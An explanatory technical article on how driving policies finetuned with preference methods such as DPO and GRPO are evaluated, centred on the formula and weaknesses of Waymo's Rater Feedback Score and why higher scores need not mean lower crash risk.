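# How learned driving policies finetuned on preference data are validated for safety before deployment

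## What is a driving policy finetuned on preferences, and what must be shown before it is deployed?

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and a route command, and outputs a planned trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. A controller then turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Older self-driving systems split this work among separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path. An end-to-end system may keep some of that structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a system as end-to-end when training optimises the whole mapping for the final driving output.

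*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo that illustrates the format. The policy receives video from eight cameras, four seconds of past positions with speed and acceleration, and one of three commands: go straight, go left or go right. It has to return the next five seconds of positions. The commands don't specify lane changes, speed or small swerves around obstacles, so the policy has to decide those itself.

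### Why imitation falls short

Training usually begins with imitation learning. Engineers collect logs of expert driving, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until the policy's outputs resemble what the expert did:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is what the sensors recorded at one moment, $y_i$ is the trajectory the expert then drove, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the policy's trajectory and the expert's, often as a distance between positions. Human driving logs are plentiful, so the method scales well.

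Once the policy drives, a small error puts the car slightly off the expert's path, where the camera images differ a little from those in the logs, and the next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes this compounding and introduces DAgger, a method that collects expert corrections in the situations the learner itself gets into. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates Ross and Bagnell's earlier bound on the effect. If the policy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, its shortfall against the expert over $H$ steps can grow like $\epsilon H^2$, up to a maximum of $H$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, that is 10, compared with 0.1 if every error stayed isolated. The 2020 paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid the squared term in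 the worst case, even if it can query an expert. Driving is easier than the worst case because a drifting car can normally steer back to the lane centre. But the policy must have learned to do this, and expert logs contain few examples because experts rarely drift.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, addressed that shortage by perturbing recorded expert driving to create collisions and departures from the road. They added training losses that penalise such events and ran the resulting model on a real car. Training on something besides imitation is therefore older than preference finetuning.

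Distance from the logged trajectory is also a poor measure of driving quality. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. Suppose the expert stops one metre behind a queue. A plan that ends 1.5 metres further on hits the last car, while one that ends 1.5 metres further back leaves a bigger gap, yet both have the same mean squared error. When overtaking, even a slight deviation from the human path can cause a collision while barely increasing the loss. There are often several sensible things a driver could do, and the loss also penalises a policy for choosing a different one from the logged driver.

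### How finetuning changes the policy

Finetuning trains the imitation-trained policy further on another signal. With preference data, engineers first freeze a copy of the policy as a reference. They then sample several trajectories for each scene, have a judge choose among them, and adjust $\theta$ to make the chosen trajectories more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The judge can be a person or a model. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) samples 12 trajectories per scene, has a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) pick one, and pairs it with each of the other 11.

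The most direct way to use such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for language models. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid o)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid o)}\right)\right]$$

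where $o$ is the scene, $y_w$ the preferred trajectory, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta(y \mid o)$ the probability that the policy in training assigns to a trajectory, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same for the frozen reference. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs in the data.

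The formula comes from an older recipe, in which engineers fit a reward model $r$ to human comparisons and then look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(o,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. They assumed that the chance of a judge preferring one option depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the one term that is hard to compute cancels. Training then needs no separate reward model, and the ratios between the two policies' probabilities keep the penalty in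 the objective.

At the start of finetuning the two policies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the preferred trajectory then becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$ but only to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$, which leaves more loss for training to reduce. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point.

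The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios. The loss can therefore fall while both trajectories become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster, and the lost probability moves to trajectories that nobody compared. This is a more serious problem for a car than for a text generator, and it is a reason to test the whole policy rather than just the pairs.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, works from scores instead of pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a language model on mathematics. For each scene the program samples a group of $G$ trajectories, gives each a reward $r_i$ (from a reward model fitted to human judgements, or from rules), and computes an advantage relative to the group:

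$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Treating each trajectory as a single output, the training program then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat{A}_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right]$$

where $\rho_i$ is the trajectory's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that sampled it. The clipping, with width $c$, removes the incentive to change that probability by a large factor in one update.

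Four trajectories with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have advantages of 0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the last. Rewards of 0.91, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.90 give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how much worse the worst trajectory was, so a crash and a slightly rough stop can receive the same penalty. When all the samples are poor, training still reinforces the least poor one.

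Both methods therefore keep the policy close to its imitation-trained start. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this: the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty does not guarantee safety, because training computes it only on the finetuning scenes, which puts no limit on how far behaviour shifts in other scenes. A policy that stays close to its reference also keeps most of the reference's faults.

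### Where the preferences come from

"Preference data" comes from very different sources. In the simplest kind, people grade trajectories. At selected moments in Waymo's dataset, expert labellers rated three different five-second trajectories from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), with at least one of the three rated above 6. Waymo released these ratings for the 479 validation segments and used them to build a test metric, the Rater Feedback Score, but the three trajectories can also be ranked to make training pairs.

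People's preferences can instead express a driving style. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists TrajHF as a method that uses GRPO to align a planner with human driving preferences. Shang and colleagues object that TrajHF concentrates on style without explicitly considering safety. Drive My Way fits the policy to a single person's habits.

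Expert takeovers are a third kind of signal. When an expert takes control from the policy, the takeover marks a situation the policy was handling badly and shows a better action. *TakeAD* (2025) trains on these moments, first by DAgger-style imitation and then by preference optimization. The "expert" can be a safety driver in a real car or a program in a simulator, so the term needs checking in each study of this type.

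When rules build the preference pairs, no human judges the trajectories. Shang and colleagues prefer trajectories that are close to the human path and have a high rule-based safety score, and reject ones that look human but score badly on safety. In VL-DPO, a vision-language model chooses the preferred trajectories. People influence those choices only indirectly, through the text and images used to train the model, and its agreement with human raters should be measured.

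In their survey of such methods, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the construction of pairs the central design choice. If the compared trajectories show no real trade-off, such as one between comfort and safety, the policy learns little from finetuning.

### One scene in three kinds of test

*DriveE2E* (2025) divides tests of a driving policy by what controls the other road users and where the car's observations come from. Suppose a van is parked half across a lane on a narrow street and a car is approaching from the other side. The recorded driver slowed, let the oncoming car through, and passed the van on its left with one metre to spare. The policy under test plans nearly the same manoeuvre but drifts 0.4 metres closer to the van.

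In an open-loop test, the policy receives the recorded images and returns a plan, which is scored. The average displacement error is at most 0.4 metres, which looks good. A rule-based open-loop score, such as that of the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, rolls the plan forward for a few seconds against the recorded traffic and checks for collisions, and this plan passes. The next test image comes from the log again, with the car back on the expert's path, so the drift does not affect the rest of the test.

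Pseudo-closed-loop testing adds one round of consequences. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, the basis of NAVSIM's second version, render synthetic camera views before any policy takes the test. The views lie around the point the expert reached after four seconds, every half metre to the side (up to two metres) and every five metres along the road. In the first stage the policy's plan runs for four seconds among simulated vehicles that react to it, and ends somewhere. In the second stage the policy plans afresh from each synthetic view, and views near its own endpoint count most:

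$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}_i\, s_{2,i}, \qquad \hat{w}_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the first-stage score, $s_{2,i}$ is the score from view $i$, $x_i$ is that view's position and $\hat{x}$ is the policy's endpoint. Suppose the first stage ends alongside the van, 0.4 metres to the right of where the expert was. With positions in metres and the default $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, about two thirds of the weight falls on the view half a metre to the right and most of the rest on the expert's position. Views a metre or more to the right would already touch the van, and Cao and colleagues discard start points in collision. The policy must then show that it can get past the van after starting too close to it, in a single follow-up from a viewpoint chosen in advance.

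A closed-loop simulation plays out the whole encounter. The simulator moves the car and generates new images from its new position, then the policy plans again, and this cycle repeats. The drift may grow until the car scrapes the van, or the policy may correct it. If the policy sets off early, the oncoming driver may or may not brake. These outcomes depend on how realistic the simulated images and drivers are. The term "closed-loop" also covers simulations such as *DriveE2E*, which generates new observations for the tested car but replays the other vehicles from recordings, so the oncoming car would never brake in response. Driving on a real road is closed-loop too, but it costs money and is risky, and nobody can rerun the same encounter.

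### Three claims that need separate evidence

Human judgements on scenes held out from training can support a developer's claim that people prefer the finetuned policy's driving, but they only compare trajectories. A trajectory graded 3 is better than one graded 2, even though neither should be driven.

The claim that the policy performs better on a benchmark is a different one, and it holds only for that benchmark's scenes, rules and simulator. Guan and colleagues insist that a low displacement error, a high NAVSIM score and a high closed-loop driving score are different claims, and that none of them justifies calling a method the best unless the evaluation protocol is stated. They also warn against substituting preference learning for closed-loop validation, since raters' labels depend on their instructions and on how the scene is framed.

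A release decision also requires a third claim, that the policy's rate of harm on public roads, in the places and conditions where it will operate, is acceptably low. Average scores can hide that rate almost completely. Waymo's researchers searched 6,391,012 miles of logs for rare and difficult situations. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or some 0.03% of all the driving. A policy that failed on every one of those miles and drove perfectly everywhere else would still be right for 99.97% of the distance, but it would fail about once every 3,000 miles, counting one failure per mile. A benchmark of only rare scenes would expose such failures, but its average isn't a rate of harm either, because the benchmark doesn't reflect how often a car meets each scene. To calculate a rate of harm from scores, a developer has to know how often each situation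 occurs, how often the policy fails in it, and how much harm those failures cause.

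## How is a human preference score for driving computed?

Raters can grade only a few trajectories per scene, so a preference score must include a rule that uses those grades to score any other trajectory a policy might plan. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) is a good example because the company has published the scenes, the grading criteria and the formula.

### The scenes

WOD-E2E, the dataset the score is based on, has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in eleven categories. Nine cover specific situations: construction zones, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, vehicles cutting in, debris or animals on the road, and special vehicles such as ambulances. The tenth, "spotlight", holds difficult scenes that Waymo's staff picked by hand after searching the logs with the Gemini model, and the eleventh holds everything else.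 Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for the public challenge, states that such events occur in less than 0.003% of daily driving, a tenth of the share implied by the mileages in the previous section.

Waymo provides the full driving log for 2,037 training segments and 479 validation segments. For the other 1,505 segments, which are used for testing, research teams get only the first 12 seconds and submit a plan for what comes next. Teams can submit at most six times in 30 days. Some cities appear only in the test set. Human raters graded one frame in each segment, and Waymo withholds the grades for the test segments. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard still accepts entries.

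These logs contain an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous driving, according to Waymo's page for the dataset, *End-to-End Driving*. A policy that imitates the logs is therefore partly imitating Waymo's software, and nobody outside the company can tell in which segments.

### From a scene to three graded trajectories

Labellers first watch the whole video to identify the critical event and decide how the car should respond. They then choose the critical moment, which the WOD-E2E paper defines as the earliest frame where the event is visible in the camera images. The instructions also ask for a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for example by starting to brake. Since the policy receives the car's recent speed and acceleration, it may be able to infer the beginning of the right response from them. That makes RFS a weak test of how early a policy notices a hazard.

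A motion-prediction network such as Wayformer generates up to 64 trajectories starting at the critical moment. Software groups these by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then selects a varied set of trajectories, usually fewer than 12. Raters pick three. At least one must be optimal or appropriate driving, and the other two should show different behaviour that may be worse. Raters don't draw trajectories themselves, so a good manoeuvre never receives a grade if the network didn't generate it.

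Each of the three trajectories starts with 10 points. The raters judge it on five criteria:

| Criterion | What counts as a fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | collisions, near misses, other unsafe conditions | 2 |
| Legality | breaking traffic law, including rules about emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | responding too late to events | 2 |
| Braking necessity | unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
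| Efficiency | needless lane changes, hesitation, overreaction | 1 |

The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when several faults occur together. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score at which a trajectory is safe and feasible. The best trajectory in every scene scored at least 6, although the stated requirement was above 6.

Under these rules, a trajectory whose only fault is a near miss scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and hesitates. A trajectory that breaks a traffic law and reacts late scores 6 and still counts as safe and feasible. Raters may well score a collision lower in practice, but the written rules allow extra deductions only when faults combine.

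The raters also see what a driver couldn't, because their tool shows the full 20 seconds, including what the other road users did after the critical moment. They check each candidate trajectory against that recorded future. If a pedestrian steps towards the kerb and then stops, braking for her looks sensible at the critical moment but may look unnecessary to a rater who has watched her stop. The recorded road users don't respond to the candidate trajectory, so if it pulls out in front of an oncoming car, the rater has to imagine whether that car would have braked.

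### From three grades to a score

RFS compares the policy's plan with each of the three graded trajectories at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Each graded position is surrounded by a rectangle, which Waymo calls a trust region, and a plan inside it earns the full grade. At higher speeds, the rectangle extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side at 3 seconds, increasing to 7.2 metres and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. Waymo allows more error along the direction of travel because depth is hard to judge from cameras, according to the challenge page.

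At lower speeds the limits shrink. The scaling factor depends on the initial speed $v$ of the graded trajectory, in metres per second. It is one half up to 1.4 m/s, then rises in a straight line and stays at 1 from 11 m/s upwards:

$$\mathrm{scale}(v) = \min\left\{1,\ 0.5 + \frac{\max\{v - 1.4,\ 0\}}{19.2}\right\}$$

To compare the plan with graded trajectory $j$ at time $t$, divide its error along the direction of travel by the scaled limit for that direction, do the same for the sideways error, and call the larger of the two ratios $m_j(t)$. If trajectory $j$ has the grade $s_j$, the plan earns

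$$q_j(t) = s_j \times 0.1^{\max\{m_j(t) - 1,\; 0\}}$$

An error of twice the limit therefore leaves a tenth of the grade. The score for the scene takes the best match at each time, averages the two times, and never falls below 4:

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \max\left\{4,\ \frac{1}{2}\Big(\max_j q_j(3) + \max_j q_j(5)\Big)\right\}$$

For example, if a car starts at 6.2 m/s (about 22 km/h), the scale is $0.5 + 4.8/19.2 = 0.75$, so the limits along the direction of travel are 3.0 metres at 3 seconds and 5.4 metres at 5 seconds. Raters gave a score of 10 to a trajectory in which the car slows down. The policy's plan follows the same line but brakes less, so it is 3.6 metres ahead of that trajectory at 3 seconds and 8.1 metres ahead at 5 seconds. In this example, the other two graded trajectories are assumed to be too far away to affect the score.

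| Time | Error | Limit | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 3.6 m | 3.0 m | 1.2 | $10 \times 0.1^{0.2} \approx 6.3$ |
| 5 s | 8.1 m | 5.4 m | 1.5 | $10 \times 0.1^{0.5} \approx 3.2$ |

The mean is about 4.7. If the plan had overshot by 3.0 and 5.4 metres, it would have scored a perfect 10, even though 5.4 metres is longer than most cars. In the braking example from the previous section, a plan that runs 1.5 metres too far hits the back of a queue. That plan would also score 10 if raters had given the correct stop a 10, because even at walking pace the limits are 2.0 metres at 3 seconds and 3.6 metres at 5 seconds.

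A plan consists of 20 positions, one every quarter of a second, but the score uses only two of them. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* that the positions in between can drift without affecting the score.

The score has a floor of 4, so it can't distinguish between some plans of very different quality. Xu and colleagues show a scene in which all three graded trajectories turn left and the policy turns right, and the policy's plan scores 4. A plan that exactly matches a trajectory graded 1 also scores 4, as does a good manoeuvre that resembles none of the graded trajectories.

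Published descriptions of the formula differ on two details. The paper takes the maximum over the graded trajectories, whereas the challenge page assigns the grade of the closest one. If a plan lies inside the rectangles of two trajectories graded 6 and 10 but is nearer to the 6, it scores 10 under the paper's rule and 6 under the challenge page's. The second difference is the floor, which *NTR* (2026), a paper on a planning network, describes as applying at each time before the averaging. The 3.2 in the worked example would then become a 4, and the scene would score about 5.2 instead of 4.7. Scores that research teams calculate themselves on the validation set may therefore not be comparable with each other, unlike scores from Waymo's test server.

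### What the totals look like

The leaderboard score is the mean of eleven category averages, so a scene in a small category counts more than one in a large category. Since every scene scores between 4 and 10, the overall scores are close together. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, list the ten best earlier methods with published test scores, which range from 7.84 to 8.079. Their own system scores 8.135. It leaves the driving network unchanged and adds a small controller that sets how strongly the network's written reasoning influences the plan. They trained the controller on 120 of the human-graded validation frames.

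The scores of these eleven systems span about 0.3 points. Ignoring the category weights, a difference of that size could come from slightly shorter hesitations in every scene or from one scene in twenty falling from 10 to 4, and the average doesn't show which.

A score of 10 is not a realistic target either. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a policy finetuned on these same human grades, reports that the logged drives themselves scored 8.13 on the validation set. They may have lost some points because raters disliked the driving, and others because the logged paths fell outside every rectangle. A test score of 8.135 does not show that a policy drives better than the logs, because the 8.13 comes from different scenes.

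### RFS against displacement error and rule-based scores

Xu and colleagues devised RFS because they considered the usual open-loop metrics unsuited to rare scenes. Average displacement error (ADE) penalises sensible alternatives to the logged path, such as braking for a fallen scooter when the logged driver swerved. PDMS, the rule-based score of the NAVSIM benchmark, requires the positions and future paths of everything the car might hit, which are hard to annotate for a flock of birds. It also heavily penalises leaving the road, even when putting two wheels on the verge is the best way to avoid a crash, and rewards comfort when comfort should hardly matter.

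They then plotted RFS against ADE for 19 leaderboard submissions and found that the two were only mildly related. WayNet had one of the lowest ADEs, 2.8 metres, but a lower RFS than most. HMVLM, which had no reinforcement learning after its initial training, had a worse ADE than many submissions but an RFS near the top, at 7.736. According to the challenge page, the leaderboard measures ADE to the highest-graded trajectory instead of the logged one. If the plot uses those figures, the two metrics rank policies differently even though both depend on the raters' choices.

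This divergence shows that the metrics measure different things. Xu and colleagues go further and take it as confirmation that RFS is needed, but either metric could be the misleading one. The researchers also report that RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they finetuned a baseline model on rare scenes, added cameras and gave it several sampled plans to choose from. One would expect these changes to help, so the result is reassuring, but each step raised RFS by only 0.08 or 0.09 points.

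The supplement to the paper's 2026 conference version reports a better test. Xu and colleagues moved a simulated car along trajectories with known RFS while the surrounding traffic reacted to it, and recorded collisions, road departures, progress and similar outcomes. Ranking by RFS gave the same best trajectory as these outcomes 82% of the time, compared with 51% for ADE. Because the car followed a fixed path throughout, the policy never had to replan from a position its own driving had led to. The experiment therefore supports using RFS to rank plans, but provides much less support for the supplement's claim that RFS is a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety.

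*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result on 151 of the validation scenes. Annotators compared each plan with the logged drive and judged whether the plan added a threat. They judged that 40% of the plans in the highest RFS band did. In one scene, the logged car yields to a cyclist, but the trajectory that raters had graded 10 does not, and neither does the plan that matched it. In another, a plan scored 10 even though it was heading for the edge of the road on a sharp turn. Sun and colleagues attribute this to how RFS measures distance on tight curves.

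ADE tracked the added threats somewhat better than RFS did within a single planner's output, but it did not track them across planners. A reimplementation of Poutine had the lowest five-second ADE of three planners, 2.44 metres, and added a threat in 65% of scenes. The planner with the highest ADE, 2.62 metres, added one in 51%.

The 32 kinds of threat include poor-quality driving as well as collision risks, and Sun and colleagues told annotators to count possible future hazards, so these percentages are not crash rates. Outside annotators also agreed with one another less than the project's researchers did. Because the logged drive is the standard for the labels, they favour any metric that measures distance from it, including ADE. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a bad plan can score 10 than that ADE is the better metric.

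## What does a higher preference score show about risk?

A plan can score 10 and still be dangerous, but there are good reasons to expect some connection between danger and a score averaged over many scenes. Raters deduct two points each for unsafe driving, illegal driving and late reactions, and such faults are likely in these scenes. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate scenes from several driving datasets from 0 to 100 for how rare, complex and risky they were. The top tenth of WOD-E2E averaged about 93, and the rest was also rated well above the other datasets. Many of the third-ranked trajectories have grades below 6, so a policy that copies them scores badly. If finetuning moves a policy from copying those to copying the top-ranked ones, the policy has probably become safer in those scenes.

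In Waymo's own check, RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as researchers improved a baseline model, but this is limited evidence that a higher score means lower risk. The researchers gave no collision figures for any of the four versions, and some of the rise could be unrelated to crashes. For instance, a model finetuned on Waymo's drives learns the speeds and lane positions typical of Waymo's cars, which may bring its plans closer to the graded ones. The later simulator experiment recorded collisions, but it ranked fixed trajectories within a scene and didn't test whether a policy with a higher average RFS crashes less often.

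### What a gain of 0.08 can consist of

Rowe and colleagues used the human grades directly as a training reward. Their policy, Poutine, is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that first learned to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's difficult scenes. They then finetuned it with GRPO, sampling eight plans for each graded scene and rewarding each plan according to its RFS, with an additional reward for correct formatting. The reward had no separate term for collisions. The paper says the finetuning data was the 479 graded validation scenes, and its progress plots show runs that trained on 416 of them and held out 63. On Waymo's hidden test set, the score rose from 7.91 before finetuning to 7.99 after.

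Very different changes in driving could produce that gain of 0.08. The table weights all 1,505 test scenes equally instead of using the category weights.

| Change in the affected scenes | Gain per scene | Scenes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan avoids one major fault | 2 | 4% (60 scenes) |
| Plan avoids one minor fault | 1 | 8% (120 scenes) |
| Plan is 0.6 m closer to a graded position, with no change in safety | 1.8 | 4% (65 scenes) |
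| Plan goes from the floor of 4 to a perfect match | 6 | 1.3% (20 scenes) |

The third row reuses the worked example from the previous section, where a plan was 3.6 metres ahead of the graded position at 3 seconds and the limit was 3.0. Moving the plan back to the limit raises the points at that moment from 6.3 to 10. Whether those 0.6 metres change the risk depends on what is in front of the car.

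The gain in the mean score is also a net figure, so it can include scenes that got worse. Suppose finetuning removes a fault that lowers the score by two points from 5% of the scenes (75) and adds a two-point fault to another 1% (15). The mean rises by 0.08. If the faults removed were slow reactions and the faults added are collisions, the policy has become more dangerous even though its score has gone up.

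Other factors change the score by more than 0.08. Before GRPO, the same policy scored 8.12 on the validation scenes and 7.91 on the test scenes, a difference of 0.21. Leaving out the machine-written scene descriptions during pretraining lowered the validation score by 0.18, and leaving out the Japanese driving data lowered it by 0.17. Rowe and colleagues give no error bars for the test scores. Assuming scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is about 0.25 for 63 scenes and 0.05 for 1,505. A scene-by-scene comparison of the two versions would be more precise, but outside teams can't make one because Waymo withholds the test grades.

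### Larger gains, from a model's choices

VL-DPO produced a much bigger increase, and a model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the preferred trajectory in every preference pair. VL-DPO started with a motion-forecasting network that receives a road map, traffic-light states and the tracked movements of other road users, so it is not strictly an end-to-end driving policy. Gemini received camera images and overhead drawings of the network's 12 candidate trajectories. It described the scene, listed the hazards and recommended a manoeuvre before picking a trajectory. Training combined these choices with imitation of the trajectory that human raters had graded highest.

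| Finetuning | Source of the signal | RFS | ADE over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | logged driving only | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| VL-DPO alone | model | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-graded trajectory | people | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation plus DPO on human grades | people | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation plus VL-DPO | people and model | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Imitating the human-preferred trajectory accounts for 0.55 of the total gain of 0.87. Gemini's choices alone added much less and made the displacement error worse. Its picks were only slightly closer to the raters' judgements than the network's own most likely trajectory, with an RFS of 7.30 against 7.23. Yet when added to imitation, DPO on Gemini's choices beat DPO on human grades. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because Gemini supplies up to 11 comparisons per scene and the human grades only three. That is plausible, but the experiment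 changed both the judge and the number of comparisons, so it can't separate their effects.

The paper reports no collisions. Its only illustration of higher-scoring driving shows a jaywalking pedestrian who has almost finished crossing. The earlier versions of the policy hold back, while the finetuned version drives on sooner, which Xu and colleagues describe as more efficient and human-like. They may well be right, since raters deduct points for overcautious braking, but the improvement in this scene consists of driving less cautiously near a pedestrian.

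These scores aren't comparable with those on Waymo's leaderboard, because the network had different training data and inputs. Among published methods scored on the hidden test set, Seo and Joa's system had the highest score in October 2026, at 8.135. *DriveMA* (2026) scored 8.079, an ensemble version of *NTR* 8.046, RAP 8.043 and Poutine 7.986.

### A perfect score for hitting a pedestrian

This illustrative example uses numbers chosen to fit the formula. A car is travelling at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 19.5 metres ahead of its front bumper. In the trajectory that raters graded 10, the car brakes at once, stops after 3 seconds and 16.5 metres, and stays there, 3 metres short of the pedestrian.

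The policy under test plans to start braking 0.7 seconds later and brake harder. It also stops after 3 seconds, but 4 metres further on. Its front bumper reaches the pedestrian at about 3 m/s (11 km/h).

At 11 m/s and above, RFS allows an error along the direction of travel of 4.0 metres at 3 seconds and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. The plan is 4 metres off at both times, so it earns the full grade of 10. Other stopping points give these results:

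| Distance beyond the graded stop | Position of the front bumper | RFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 3 m short of the pedestrian | 10 |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 m short | 10 |
| 4 m | 1 m past | 10 |
| 5 m | 2 m past | 7.8 |
| 6 m | 3 m past | 6.6 |

Even the last plan scores above 6, Waymo's minimum for safe and feasible driving. The raters graded a safe stop, and the formula applied that grade to plans they never saw, which end in collisions.

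The result can depend on which version of the formula a team uses. Suppose one of the other graded trajectories runs 5 metres past the safe stop, and the raters gave it a 2 because it hits the pedestrian. The plan that runs 4 metres too far is only 1 metre from that trajectory. Under the closest-trajectory rule, which *NTR* follows, the plan gets 2 points at each time, and the floor raises the scene's score to 4. The rule in the WOD-E2E paper takes the maximum, so the plan still scores 10. The closest-trajectory rule helps only if the raters happened to grade a similar collision.

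Narrower limits would catch this plan, but they would also penalise harmless differences, such as stopping 4 metres earlier. Setting the limits by the distance to the nearest person or object would require their positions, and Waymo designed RFS to work without that information.

### From a mean score to a rate of harm

Sort the situations a car meets into types, numbered $k$. The expected harm per mile is then

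$$\sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k\, h_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ is how often the car meets situation $k$ per mile, $p_k$ is the probability that the policy crashes in it, and $h_k$ is the average harm of such a crash. The overall RFS is

$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{k=1}^{11} \bar{s}_k$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the mean score in category $k$. The score contains no $\lambda_k$. Each category counts equally, whether a car meets it once a week or once a year, and ordinary driving is absent even though it makes up nearly all the mileage. Finetuning changes the network's parameters for every scene, so a policy can gain points on the rare scenes and get worse on a daily commute without any effect on RFS.

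Suppose finetuning removes a one-point fault from half of the debris scenes but, in 1% of the pedestrian scenes, replaces a plan that scores 10 with one that hits someone and scores 4. The debris average rises by 0.5 and the pedestrian average falls by 0.06, so the overall score rises by 0.04. A developer who looked only at the overall score would release a policy that has started to hit pedestrians.

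The score also barely reflects severity. Because no scene scores below 4, the worst possible crash lowers the score by at most 6 points, the same as one unnecessary braking in each of six scenes. The floor also affects GRPO training. If all eight plans sampled for a scene score 4, none has an advantage over the others, so the policy learns nothing from the reward in a scene it handles badly.

An average can also hide poor results on the hardest scenes. *DriveMA* reports results for the "spotlight" category separately, and its smaller model scores 8.060 overall but only 7.251 there, which was still the best spotlight result in the paper's comparison. Of two older methods, DiffusionLTF scores higher than Swin-Trajectory overall (7.717 to 7.543) but lower on the spotlight scenes (6.414 to 6.670). The spotlight score is also an average, so it can still hide a few terrible plans.

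Song, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *DriveCritic* that without a public rubric, nobody can say what separates a grade of 7 from an 8. The deductions described in the WOD-E2E paper partly answer this objection, although very different faults can still add up to the same grade. Each trajectory has only one grade, so readers can't tell whether raters would agree on it. Random disagreement would largely cancel out over 1,505 scenes, but a bias shared by all raters would remain. If the instructions lead every rater to treat near misses too leniently, adding scenes will produce a more precise average that is still too lenient.

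### Scoring above the logged drives

Several policies now score higher than the 8.13 that the logged drives received on the validation set, but these scores alone don't show that the policies drive more safely than people. Seo and Joa report 8.30 on 358 validation scenes they held out from training. The underlying driving network scored 8.24 on the same scenes before they added their controller. DIAL, the reinforcement-learning method of Lu and colleagues, also scores above the logged drives.

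The logged driving's score of 8.13 isn't a purely human score, because some of that driving was autonomous. Comparing a policy's score with it would be unfair even if a person had driven every mile. A policy trained on human grades can learn which speeds and positions tend to match the graded trajectories, while the driver was just trying to get through the scene.

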